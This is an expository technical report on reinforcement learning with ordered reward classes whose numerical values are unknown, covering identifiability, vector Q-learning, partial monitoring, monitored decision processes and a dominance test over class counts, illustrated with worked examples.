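# Acting on ordered reward classes without knowing their numerical values

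## Reward classes, reward values and what it means to identify them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In the textbook version, each reward is a number and the agent tries to maximize the total. In many problems, nobody has good numbers. A person can call an outcome bad, fair or good without knowing whether the step from bad to fair matters more than the step from fair to good. An agent that learns from such verdicts has *ordinal information*, which is the ranking of the outcomes, but lacks *cardinal information*, which is the relative sizes of the differences between them.

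Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, gives two cases where a designer can rank the outcomes but any particular numbers would be a guess. In one, a robot crosses hostile ground where each zone is rated safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. In the other, a computer-controlled player in a strategy game must decide what to build next.

### States, actions, policies and expected utility

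A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives a reward. When the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*.

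Rewards that come later usually count for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent has to wait. With a rate of 0.5, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and an endless run of them adds up to 2. This discounted total is the *return*. Because of chance, one policy can lead to many different returns, so the standard approach is to choose the policy with the highest average return, weighting each return by its probability. Decision theorists call this maximising expected utility, where utility is the number attached to an outcome. For example, a gamble that gives utility 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 2.

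### Two steps from an outcome to a reward

A *discrete reward function* takes only finitely many values. One can split it into two steps. The first sorts each outcome into one of finitely many *reward classes*, and the second assigns each class a number, its *class value*. After acting, the agent observes the outcome's class, such as "fair", but not the class value.

Weng keeps the usual states, actions and transition probabilities of a decision process but replaces numerical rewards with classes on a finite ordered scale. Each policy then has a *class-count vector*, the expected number of times it yields each class, with later occurrences discounted. If the class values were known, the worth of a policy would be the sum of each class's count multiplied by its value. The agent can estimate the counts from experience, and they capture everything about how the environment responds to it, so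 only the class values are needed to determine a policy's worth from its counts. This separation assumes that two histories with the same counts are equally good, an assumption that Weng makes explicit and that is implicit in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some similar set-ups leave a different part of the problem unknown. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, covers rewards drawn from a finite list of known values, where the agent is unsure which value an action will produce. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) let a human teacher rate actions as bad, average or good, but fix the values in advance at 0, 1/2 and 1. Their algorithm estimates the teacher's mean rating and rounds it to the nearest level, so an action that the teacher calls good half the time and bad the other half is classed as average. Taking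 a mean makes sense only if the ratings are already numbers that can be averaged.

The phrase "discrete reward function" can also refer to a list of complete reward functions. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, describes an agent that does not know its reward function but has a finite set of candidates and a probability for each. According to LessWrong's *value learning* entry, Daniel Dewey proposed something similar in 2011, with a pool of possible utility functions weighted by how likely each is given what the agent has seen. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can fetch money, worth 10 under a "banker" reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under a "doctor" one. The robot gives each function a probability of 1/2 until it asks a parent which is correct. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning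 for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), the candidates are sets of weights on terrain features. The list needs enough well-spread values to express a preference such as water being ten times worse than grass.

Every candidate in such a list assigns a number to each class. Both meanings apply when someone lists several possible values for a class. For example, if bad is 0 and good is 1, then the guesses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for fair give three candidate reward functions. In this report, "discrete reward function" has the first meaning until the later discussion of how to choose while many values remain possible, which uses the second.

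### Labels, order and size

Class labels may come without a ranking. An agent that sees only "red", "green" and "blue" can learn how often each colour follows each action, but it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Suppose an agent learns that the blue reward class is better than green, and green better than red. The values assigned to the classes must then increase from red to green to blue, but any increasing values will fit, such as 0, 1, 2 or 0, 9, 10. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) works with rewards of this type, which it numbers from 1 to n. This numbering can mislead, since it suggests that the gap between 1 and 2 equals the gap between 2 and 3, and nothing in the feedback supports that. A more recent method, in *Reward Learning through* (2026), also relies only on the order of the classes. It learns from recorded stretches of behaviour that a teacher has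 labelled bad, neutral or good, and it uses the labels as targets for the ranking of its predicted returns.

Cardinal values give the relative sizes of the gaps between reward classes as well as their order. They don't fix the zero point or the unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Twenty degrees is a different temperature on each scale, but if one day's rise in temperature is twice another's in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

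### One sure thing and one gamble

The following example has three classes and one decision. The classes bad, fair and good have the values 0, *x* and 1, where *x* is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the agent.

- Action A gives fair for certain.
- Action B gives good with probability 0.7 and bad otherwise.

B is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and A is worth *x*. B is better by 0.2 if *x* is 0.5, but A is better by 0.2 if *x* is 0.9. Both values of *x* are consistent with the order of the classes, so the order alone doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

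The best choice can also depend on the numerical reward values in problems that unfold over time. Weng gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action *a* brings a small reward and the agent stays put. Action *b* brings a big reward, but half the time it moves the agent to the second state, where the agent earns nothing for one step and then returns. If the big, small and zero rewards are worth 2, 1 and 0, always choosing *b* is worth 3.2 and always choosing *a* is worth 2. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, always choosing *a* is better, with a value of 18 compared with 16 for *b*.

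The discounted class counts explain the reversal. Always choosing *a* gives a count of 2 for small rewards, while always choosing *b* gives 1.6 for big rewards and 0.4 for no reward. If no reward is worth 0, *b* is better exactly when a small reward is worth less than 0.8 of a big one. Halving all the counts gives the earlier choice between A and B, with 0.8 in place of 0.7.

Weng proves that if there are only two reward classes, with values 0 and *r*, then replacing *r* by any other number of the same sign leaves the best policies unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same positive factor. With three classes, the best policies can also depend on the relative sizes of the two gaps between rewards.

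### What preferences over gambles fix

Setting bad at 0 and good at 1 may look like smuggling in numbers that the agent does not have. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 explains why it is harmless here. It concerns someone who can compare gambles as well as sure outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions:

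1. *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: the preferences do not run in a circle.
3. *Independence*: mixing the same third option, in the same proportion, into two gambles does not change which of them the person prefers.
4. *Continuity*: for any best, middle and worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

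The preferences meet all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the person does. That function is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*, meaning that the only changes allowed are multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them. Preferences over sure outcomes determine only the order of the utilities. If we know only that someone prefers good to fair and fair to bad, any numbers that increase from bad to fair to good describe that person equally well.

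The freedom to choose a multiplier and a constant is enough to place two of the classes at will, so bad can go to 0 and good to 1. After that fair has no freedom left. By continuity there is some probability *p* at which a gamble on good, with bad as the alternative, is exactly as good as fair for certain. The expected utility of that gamble is *p*, so *x* = *p*. (This is also why questions about gambles can recover a missing value.)

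Changing the scale does not affect the decision. Multiplying every value by 10 and subtracting 3 gives the classes values of −3, 10*x* − 3 and 7. B is now worth 4 and A is worth 10*x* − 3, so B is still better exactly when *x* is below 0.7. The number *x* is the gap from bad to fair divided by the gap from bad to good, and this ratio is the same on every permitted scale. With *k* classes, *k* − 2 such ratios are unknown.

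Bowling and colleagues show that a statement about the sizes of gaps between rewards is a statement about gambles. Saying that the gap from bad to fair equals the gap from fair to good means that someone is indifferent between fair for certain and an even chance of good or bad. So *x* = 0.5 describes which gambles someone would accept, and need not measure how strongly they feel.

In problems with many steps, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Bowling and colleagues prove that, with one further condition about how preferences treat time, the reward for a single step is unique only up to a positive multiplier. A constant can't be added freely because histories can differ in length, and adding 1 to the reward for every step would favour the longer ones. In the choice between A and B, each action produces exactly one outcome, and in Weng's example the counts add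 up to 2 under either policy, so the constant cancels. If the agent could stop early, it would also matter how bad compares with stopping, which would be a second unknown.

The theorem gives numbers only to someone whose preferences meet its conditions, and people's preferences may not. Completeness rules out having no preference between two options, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from indifference. They also note that independence met with early scepticism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models with human judgements, Lambert observes that the theorem justifies building numerical reward functions, but that in practice people's preferences drift and are influenced by how a screen displays the options. For such people there may be no single *x* to find. The example assumes that there is one and that the agent does not know it.

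### Identification and too little data

An agent may not know a number because it has made too few observations, or because what it observes does not depend on the number. The economist Charles Manski (2006) separates these two problems in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Identification concerns what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, while statistical inference concerns the error that comes from limited samples. Feedback *identifies* a quantity if an unlimited amount of feedback would determine that quantity uniquely.

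Suppose the agent starts out knowing neither B's 0.7 probability of a good outcome nor *x*. After ten tries of B, it may have seen six good outcomes, or eight. After 10,000 tries, the share of good outcomes will typically differ from 0.7 by about half a percentage point, so the feedback identifies the probability given enough tries. But A returns "fair" every time, whatever the value of *x* between 0 and 1, so no number of tries can identify *x*.

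Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise this by treating a data source as a function *f* that maps a reward function *R* to the data *R* would generate. If *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*′), no amount of data from that source can distinguish *R* from *R*′. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. For reward classes, the corresponding *value set* contains all assignments of class values that fit the feedback so far. In the example, with bad at 0 and good at 1, the value set is every *x* strictly between 0 and 1.

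That is already some knowledge, since it excludes an *x* of 1.2 or −0.4. Manski objects to treating identification as a yes-or-no matter because data can confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Whether a narrower range helps depends on where it falls. If the agent learned that fair is closer to bad than to good, *x* would be below 0.5 and B would be the right choice. But if it learned that fair is closer to good, *x* would lie between 0.5 and 1, and the agent still couldn't tell which choice was right.

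An assumption can fix *x* when data cannot. Equal spacing, which Kong and Yang adopt, puts fair at 1/2, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.5. But that choice depends on the assumed spacing, since the feedback would have looked the same had *x* been 0.9. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A designer with a separate reason to believe in equal spacing can rely on it, but one who picked 0, 1/2 and 1 because they were the obvious numbers has much less justification for doing so.

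The agent does not always need to know *x*. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If B gave fair instead of bad in its remaining 30% of cases, it would be worth 0.7 + 0.3*x*, which is more than *x* for every *x* below 1, so the order alone would be enough to choose B (a case of *dominance*). With B as it is, the agent needs to know whether *x* is above or below 0.7, and it cannot learn this by trying A and B again.

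## Learning how often each action leads to each class

The agent can learn its class counts from experience without knowing *x*. Standard learning algorithms work on numbers, so the classes need a numerical form that doesn't rely on made-up values. Weng turns each class into a *unit vector*, a list with a 1 in that class's place and zeros elsewhere. With the classes ordered bad, fair, good, a bad outcome becomes (1, 0, 0), a fair one (0, 1, 0) and a good one (0, 0, 1). Adding these vectors only counts outcomes, so two fair ones and a good one make (0, 2, 1).

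### The Bellman equation, class by class

Most of reinforcement learning rests on a recursion, the Bellman equation. The worth of a state under a policy is the reward the agent gets there plus the discounted worth of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. Weng keeps the recursion but makes the rewards and the worths vectors:

**v**(*s*) = **r**(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*) **v**(*s*′)

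The vector **r**(*s*) is the unit vector of the class that the policy's action yields in state *s*, or the vector of class probabilities if the action can yield several classes. The discount rate is γ, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. Each component of the equation involves only one class, so three classes give three ordinary Bellman equations, each for a problem in which one class has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0.

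The counts of 1.6 and 0.4 in Weng's two-state example come from this recursion. Let *g* be the discounted number of big rewards from the first state when the agent always chooses *b*. The agent gets one big reward immediately. Half the time it stays, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × *g*, and half the time it spends one step without a reward in the second state before returning, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × *g*. So *g* = 1 + 0.375*g*, which gives 1.6. Similarly, the discounted number of steps without a reward is *z* = 0.25 + 0.375*z*, which gives 0.4.

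Multiplying the counts by the class values then gives the policy's worth, as before. Discounting and averaging involve only multiplication and addition, so applying the values once at the end gives the same result as applying them at every step. An agent could therefore learn a policy's counts before it receives the class values.

That last multiplication requires fixed class values to exist. Weng proves that they do if preferences over count vectors meet three conditions. The preferences must be transitive and able to compare any two vectors. Adding an outcome of the same class to both vectors must not change which is better. Any advantage, however small, must outweigh any other difference if it is repeated enough times.

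### Vector Q-learning and where it stalls

The recursion needs the transition probabilities. An agent that has to learn by trial and error can use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of what follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, make each estimate a vector of class counts. All the vectors start at zero. The agent also stores a current best action *B*(*s*) for each state, at first a random one. Each step then goes as follows:

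1. In state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, usually *B*(*s*) but now and then a random one, to keep exploring.
2. It observes the class of the outcome, as a unit vector **r**, and the next state *s*′.
3. It forms a target, **r** + γ*Q*(*s*′, *B*(*s*′)), which is the outcome it just saw plus the discounted counts it expects from there on.
4. It moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a fraction α of the way towards the target.
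5. It checks whether *B*(*s*) is still the best action in *s*.

In this example, γ = 0.5, α = 0.1, and the current estimate is (0.6, 0.8, 0.6). The agent sees a fair outcome and lands in a state whose best action has the vector (0.4, 0.6, 1.0). The target is (0, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.6, 1.0) = (0.2, 1.3, 0.5). The estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, becoming (0.56, 0.85, 0.59).

Nothing so far has required a class value. Suppose the other action in that state has the vector (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), with more good outcomes and more bad ones. At step 5, ordinary Q-learning would compare two numbers and keep the larger. If bad is worth 0, the middle class *x* and good 1, the vectors are worth 0.59 + 0.85*x* and 0.9 + 0.3*x*, so the first is better only if *x* is above about 0.56. The agent doesn't know *x*, so it can't complete the step.

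The target in step 3 uses *B*(*s*′), so until the agent settles on an action in one state, it also can't settle the counts for the states that lead there. The agent can rank some pairs of vectors by dominance, and for the rest Weng and colleagues let it consult a tutor. It needs neither if it only has to evaluate a fixed policy.

Alternatively, the agent could postpone the comparison and estimate the transition probabilities and class frequencies first, then compute the count vector of any policy on request. This works for a shortlist of policies, but there can be too many policies to evaluate them all. Some of Weng and colleagues' test problems have 100 states and five actions, which allow 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, even without randomization.

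### How many tries the frequencies take

Suppose the agent tries a new action, C, 100 times and counts 18 bad outcomes, 30 fair and 52 good. Its estimates of the class probabilities are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.52. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits how wrong they can be. For *N* independent tries and *k* classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated share is within

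√( ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*N* )

of the true one. For three classes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.155 after 100 tries and 0.015 after 10,000. Cutting it in half takes four times as many tries.

The estimated worth of C is 0.52 + 0.30*x*. At *x* = 0 this is the share of good outcomes, and at *x* = 1 it is one minus the share of bad ones. For values of *x* in between, it is a weighted average of the two, so the same margin of 0.155 covers the worth of C for every *x* at once. More tries shrink the margin towards zero, but if the true shares equal the estimates, the worth of C still ranges from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on *x*.

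In problems with many steps, the agent also has to reach a state before it can try anything there. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the agent a temporary reward of 1 for arriving at a chosen state. The agent learns a policy for getting there, then uses a Hoeffding-type bound to judge whether it reaches the state often enough to study it. The algorithm ignores states that even the best such policy seldom reaches. Mistakes in those states do little harm because the agent is rarely in them.

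### Labels without an order

All of this assumes that the agent sees the class of each outcome and knows how the classes rank. Without the ranking, as with the red, green and blue labels earlier, the agent can still count how often each action leads to each label. But three labels have six possible orders, and the gaps in value between them are also unknown. Two labels have only two possible orders, but the best policy under one order is the worst under the other.

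Sometimes the agent can find out what a label means by experiment. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes a robot that must sort balls into bins by weight. Some balls are solid gold and some solid silver, and the robot can tell them apart by colour, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can find out by weighing one ball of each, and then sort the rest by colour.

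An agent can also use background knowledge, instead of an experiment, to work out which label is better. For example, a keypad might have ten buttons, one of which is right, and two lights that mean success and failure in some unknown order. An agent that presses buttons at random will see one light about nine times in ten. If it knows that random presses mostly fail, it can infer that this light means failure. It could not rank three labels this way, because a rare label might be the best or the worst.

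### A signal in place of a label

The lights on the keypad are easy to tell apart, but a prosthetic arm that learns from its user's brain signals receives a long, messy list of measurements that somehow depends on whether the user is satisfied. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent can learn from such a signal. In each round the agent sees a context, takes an action and receives a signal *y*. The signal depends on a reward *r* of 0 or 1, which the agent never sees.

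Sorting the signals into two groups by similarity isn't enough. Signals can fall into several natural groupings, and Xie and colleagues show that a method which picks the right one in one problem must pick the wrong one in another. They need three assumptions:

- The signal carries some information about the reward.
- Once the reward is given, the signal does not depend further on the context or the action. A satisfied user reacts in the same way whatever the arm did to please them.
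- The agent knows a policy that does badly enough, such as acting at random when most actions fail.

The agent looks for a policy π and a *decoder* ψ, a function that estimates the reward from each signal as a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm maximizes the difference between the average decoded reward of π and that of the bad policy, using the same decoder for both. Maximizing the average decoded reward of π alone would fail, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every signal would reach the maximum whatever the policy.

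Write *V*(π) for the true average reward of π, *m*₁ for the average of ψ(*y*) when the reward is 1, and *m*₀ for its average when the reward is 0. By the second assumption, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the same for every policy. The average decoded reward of π is then *V*(π)*m*₁ + (1 − *V*(π))*m*₀. Subtract the same expression for the bad policy and what remains is

(*V*(π) − *V*(π_bad)) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀).

For any decoder that scores successes higher than failures, raising this product means raising the true reward, which the agent has never observed.

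The product of two negative numbers is also positive, so the worst policy with an inverted decoder can also score well. The third assumption rules this out. On the keypad, random pressing succeeds with probability 0.1. The right policy and decoder score (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the worst policy and inverted decoder score (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With only two buttons, both pairs would score 0.5 and the agent could not tell them apart.

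Under these assumptions, once the agent has enough data to exclude the inverted pair, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples. For an agent that earns rewards while it learns, Xie and colleagues prove that total *regret*, the reward it loses compared with always following the best policy, grows roughly as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. This result depends heavily on the second assumption, which a brain signal may well violate by reflecting what the arm did as well as whether the user liked it.

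Later work loosens that assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the signal depend on the action too. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) lets it depend on the context, since two users may show the same satisfaction differently. It proves that regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Its method estimates which action probably produced a given signal. If one button on a ten-button keypad is correct, a success signal indicates that button, while a failure signal leaves the other nine equally likely.

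Zhang and colleagues extend this to tasks with several steps and a signal only at the end, such as a conversation with a chatbot, with regret of about *T*^(3/4) over *T* episodes. They assume that the agent knows *c*, the expected reward in any final state where its action doesn't affect that reward. The agent could not learn *c* from the signals, and without it the agent can't tell whether reaching such a state is better than reaching another. The researchers suggest that a designer set *c* to 0 for a failure such as a chatbot's generic "I don't know". That may be a sensible choice, but it comes from the designer, much like a value of *x*.

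These results concern two reward levels, where their order is enough to determine the best policy. With three levels, even a perfect decoder would give the agent only the labels bad, fair and good, without their numerical values.

### Known values, partly hidden classes

Suppose now that the agent knows every class value but doesn't always learn which class it got. For example, a shop that hears complaints about bad deliveries and nothing about the others can't tell a fair delivery from a good one. Such problems are studied under the name *partial monitoring*. In each round, the learner picks an action and an event occurs that the learner doesn't see. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and hidden event, and another gives the feedback. The learner knows both tables in advance but never sees the loss.

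Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate this with a spam filter. The filter can mark an email as spam or not spam, in which case it incurs a loss of 1 for a mistake and receives no feedback. It can also output "don't know", which incurs a loss of *c* but reveals whether the email was spam.

To find the best action, the learner only needs to estimate the differences between the actions' losses. Two actions *a* and *b* are *globally observable* if we can assign a number to each pair of action and feedback symbol so that, for every hidden event, the numbers for the symbols the actions would bring add up to the loss of *a* minus the loss of *b*. In the spam filter, the loss of "spam" minus the loss of "not spam" is −1 when the email is spam and +1 when it isn't. The condition holds if we assign −1 to the symbol "don't know" brings when the email is spam,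 +1 to the symbol it brings when the email isn't, and 0 to every other pair.

A stricter condition concerns *neighbours*. Each action is best for some long-run mixtures of events, and two actions are neighbours if the regions where they are best share a border. Neighbours are *locally observable* if the learner can estimate their difference using only those two actions and any others that tie with them all along the border. Lattimore and Szepesvári complete a classification of all problems with finitely many actions and events, according to how fast the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows over *n* rounds:

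| Type of problem | Condition | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 |
| Easy | All neighbours are locally observable | √*n* |
| Hard | All neighbours are globally observable, but some not locally | *n*^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Some neighbours are not even globally observable | *n* |

Their result for easy problems includes an extra logarithmic factor, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removes. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four types, up to logarithmic factors, when losses depend linearly on a hidden quantity. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 in an easy problem, 10,000 in a hard one and a million in a hopeless one.

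The spam filter problem can be trivial, easy, hard or hopeless, depending on whether the learner can answer "don't know" and the loss for doing so. If the loss is zero, the problem is trivial. If it is positive but at most 1/2, the problem is easy, because "don't know" is sometimes a best choice in its own right. Above 1/2, "don't know" is never best, but the learner still needs it to get information, so the problem is hard. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) attributes the difficulty of hard problems to this need to take actions the learner would otherwise avoid. If the learner can't answer "don't know", the problem is hopeless.

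The choice between A and B is hopeless in the same sense if we treat *x* as the hidden event. Suppose *x* is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the agent picks A in a fraction *q* of rounds. Its average loss per round is 0.2*q* if *x* is 0.5 and 0.2(1 − *q*) if *x* is 0.9. For any *q*, at least one of these losses is 0.1 or more. The feedback is the same in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from experience whether to change *q*.

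*Monitored Markov decision processes* extend the idea to problems with many steps. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. It can hide a reward but never reports a false one. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that sees a coin's value only after pressing a button, and pressing it carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms explore by assigning high values to whatever they haven't observed. Such an algorithm would assign high values to both a small coin nearby and a large coin further off, take the near one, and never press the button.

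If even one reward can never be observed, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume that any such reward is as low as it could be. In their example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. It therefore goes up, even if the treasure is there. This caution could also make the agent avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe, so the algorithm runs a second learning process solely to observe every reward it can. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the agent comes close to the policy that is best under this worst-case assumption, after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof assumes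 a known lower limit on the rewards, which the agent uses as the worst case.

### Rewards that leave no trace

A monitor hides the reward but not the state of the world. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses this to distinguish these problems from *partially observable* decision processes, where the state is hidden. Kosoy considers the case where the reward depends on a hidden state.

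In general, the agent can't learn what to do. Kosoy's example has two actions and three states with known rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1. The agent starts in the middle state. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the state worth 1 and the second to the state worth 0. Under the other, the actions are swapped. A different action is best under each hypothesis, but the agent makes the same observation in every state, so it can never find out which is true. This happens even though no mistake is irreversible and the agent knows the class values exactly. In the choice between A and B, the agent instead sees the class but doesn't know its value.

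Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it does not solve this problem. Kosoy points out that the replacement preserves expected utility but hides the regret. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, each action then has an expected reward of 1/2, so the agent appears to lose nothing by choosing either, even though an agent that knew the truth would earn 1 in every round.

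Some unseen rewards can still be checked. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but someone could go and look. No one could check a reward for the well-being of a deity whose existence has no observable effects. Kosoy proposes allowing only rewards that someone could check, which she calls *instrumental reward functions*.

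The definition starts from states. An *instrumental state* specifies, for every course of action the agent might take, how likely each sequence of observations is. Two hidden states with the same probabilities throughout are one instrumental state, and so must have the same reward. The reward must also respect mixtures. If a state looks exactly like a coin toss between two others, its reward is the average of theirs, since otherwise it would again depend on something that no observation could reveal. (The definition also requires continuity.)

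Kosoy proves that for every such reward function there is an experiment, a way of acting that eventually stops, whose result equals on average the reward of the state in which it began, though a single run may be far off. Running the experiment can reduce the reward. In one of her examples, an agent that wants paperclips works levers on a closed box full of scrap metal and machinery. Opening the shutter shows whether the agent has made any paperclips, but also sets the machinery moving and ruins them. So the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and open it only often enough to learn.

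Her regret bound covers agents that alternate between acting on a plausible hypothesis and experimenting. It assumes that the experiments don't take too long on average and that no mistake is permanent. It also assumes that the agent sees a label for each state but doesn't know what the label means for the reward, as with the gold and silver balls.

The restriction excludes some goals that seem reasonable. For example, a bodyguard robot may need to block a bullet with its body to save someone. If the robot can observe only a permanent blank after its destruction, then a world where the person lives and one where the person dies are the same instrumental state, so the robot can't value one above the other. Kosoy suggests that an outside advisor might help with such cases, but leaves the proof to later work.

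Applying the restriction to A and B shows that the agent lacks an action whose result depends on *x*. Asking a tutor a question could be such an action, and Kosoy's intended uses include costly questions to humans.

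## What the order of the classes decides and what it leaves open

Before an agent asks a tutor anything, it can run a short test to check whether the order of the classes already settles its choice. For example, if A always gives fair, the order is enough to choose B when B gives good 70% of the time and fair otherwise, but it doesn't settle the choice when B gives good 70% of the time and bad otherwise.

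### Counting outcomes at or above each class

Comparing counts class by class can't rank two different options with the same total count, because an option with more outcomes in one class must have fewer in another. Weng instead compares running totals from the best class down, starting with the number of good outcomes, then the number that are fair or better, and so on. One option *dominates* another if none of its running totals is lower than the other's.

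| Option | Good | Fair or better |
|---|---|---|
| A: fair for certain | 0 | 1 |
| B: good 0.7, bad 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B with fair in place of bad | 0.7 | 1 |

The changed version of B dominates A, but neither A nor the original B dominates the other. The running total in each column is the expected number of outcomes at or above that column's class. A dominant option has a running total at least as high as the other option's in every column.

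The test also works for policies that run over many steps. Weng (2012) proves in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that all policies have the same total discounted count if every step brings one outcome. For an endless run, that total is 1/(1 − γ), or 2 when the discount rate γ is 0.5.

### The dominance theorem

If two options have the same total count, the first is worth at least as much as the second under every assignment of values that respects the order if and only if it dominates the second.

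To prove this, number the classes from 1 (worst) to *k* (best), with values *v*₁ < *v*₂ < … < *v*ₖ. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) contains a proof of one direction that writes each value as the lowest value plus a series of positive steps. A fair outcome has climbed one step above bad, and a good outcome has climbed two. The number of outcomes that have climbed the step up to class *j* is therefore the number in class *j* or better. Call this number *N*ⱼ for the first option and *M*ⱼ for the second. The first option's worth minus the second's is

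Δ = Σ (*v*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ₋₁)(*N*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ), summed over *j* = 2, …, *k*.

The lowest value has dropped out because both options have the same total count.

If the first option dominates, no *N*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ is negative. Every step in value is positive, so Δ can't be negative either.

If the first option doesn't dominate, some class *m* has *N*ₘ < *M*ₘ. Let the step up to class *m* be 1 and every other step a small positive number ε. Then Δ equals *N*ₘ − *M*ₘ plus ε times a fixed number, so it is negative when ε is small enough. These values keep the classes in order but make the second option better.

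For B against A, the formula gives Δ = *x*(0.7 − 1) + (1 − *x*)(0.7 − 0) = 0.7 − *x*, which is positive when *x* is below 0.7, the same threshold as before. If B gives fair in place of bad, Δ becomes 0.7(1 − *x*), which is positive for every *x* below 1.

The second half of the proof also implies that no test using only the order can settle more comparisons than dominance does. When neither option dominates, some values consistent with the order make the first option strictly better and others make the second strictly better, so an agent that knows only the order can't tell which is better.

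Weng and colleagues use a more general test, a linear program that finds the smallest value Δ can take over the whole value set. Before the tutor has answered anything, this is almost the same as checking the *k* − 1 running totals, except that their value set requires a minimum gap between neighbouring classes. If that gap is 0.05, *x* is at most 0.95, so a gamble with a 0.97 chance of good and a 0.03 chance of bad beats fair for every allowed *x*. The gamble doesn't dominate fair, so this result comes from the assumed gap and not from the order.

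Dominance can also help an agent that is still learning. Suppose it switches, in one or more states, to an action whose count vector dominates that of its current policy. For any class values that respect the order, this is an ordinary policy improvement, so the new policy is at least as good from every state. By the theorem, the new policy's counts dominate the old policy's. The agent can keep improving this way without any class values until it reaches a comparison that dominance doesn't settle, such as the one that stalled Q-learning earlier, between (0.56, 0.85, 0.59) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.9). The second vector has more good outcomes (0.9 to 0.59), but the first has more that are fair or better (1.44 to 1.2).

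### How often one option dominates

Dominance ranks every pair of options when there are two classes, but only some pairs when there are three or more (Krishnamurthy, 2015, *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*). For example, it doesn't rank an option that yields each of three classes with probability 1/3 against one that yields the best and the worst with probability 1/2 each (Fried, 2019, *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*).

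Fried also calculates how often one of two options dominates the other. If the options are drawn independently, with every way of dividing the probability among *k* classes equally likely, the chance is 2/*k*. That is about 67% with three classes, 40% with five and 10% with twenty.

Fried's proof uses integration. A shorter derivation, not Fried's, rotates the classes. It subtracts the second option's probability for each class from the first option's. These differences add up to zero, and the first option dominates if their running total, from the best class down, never falls below zero.

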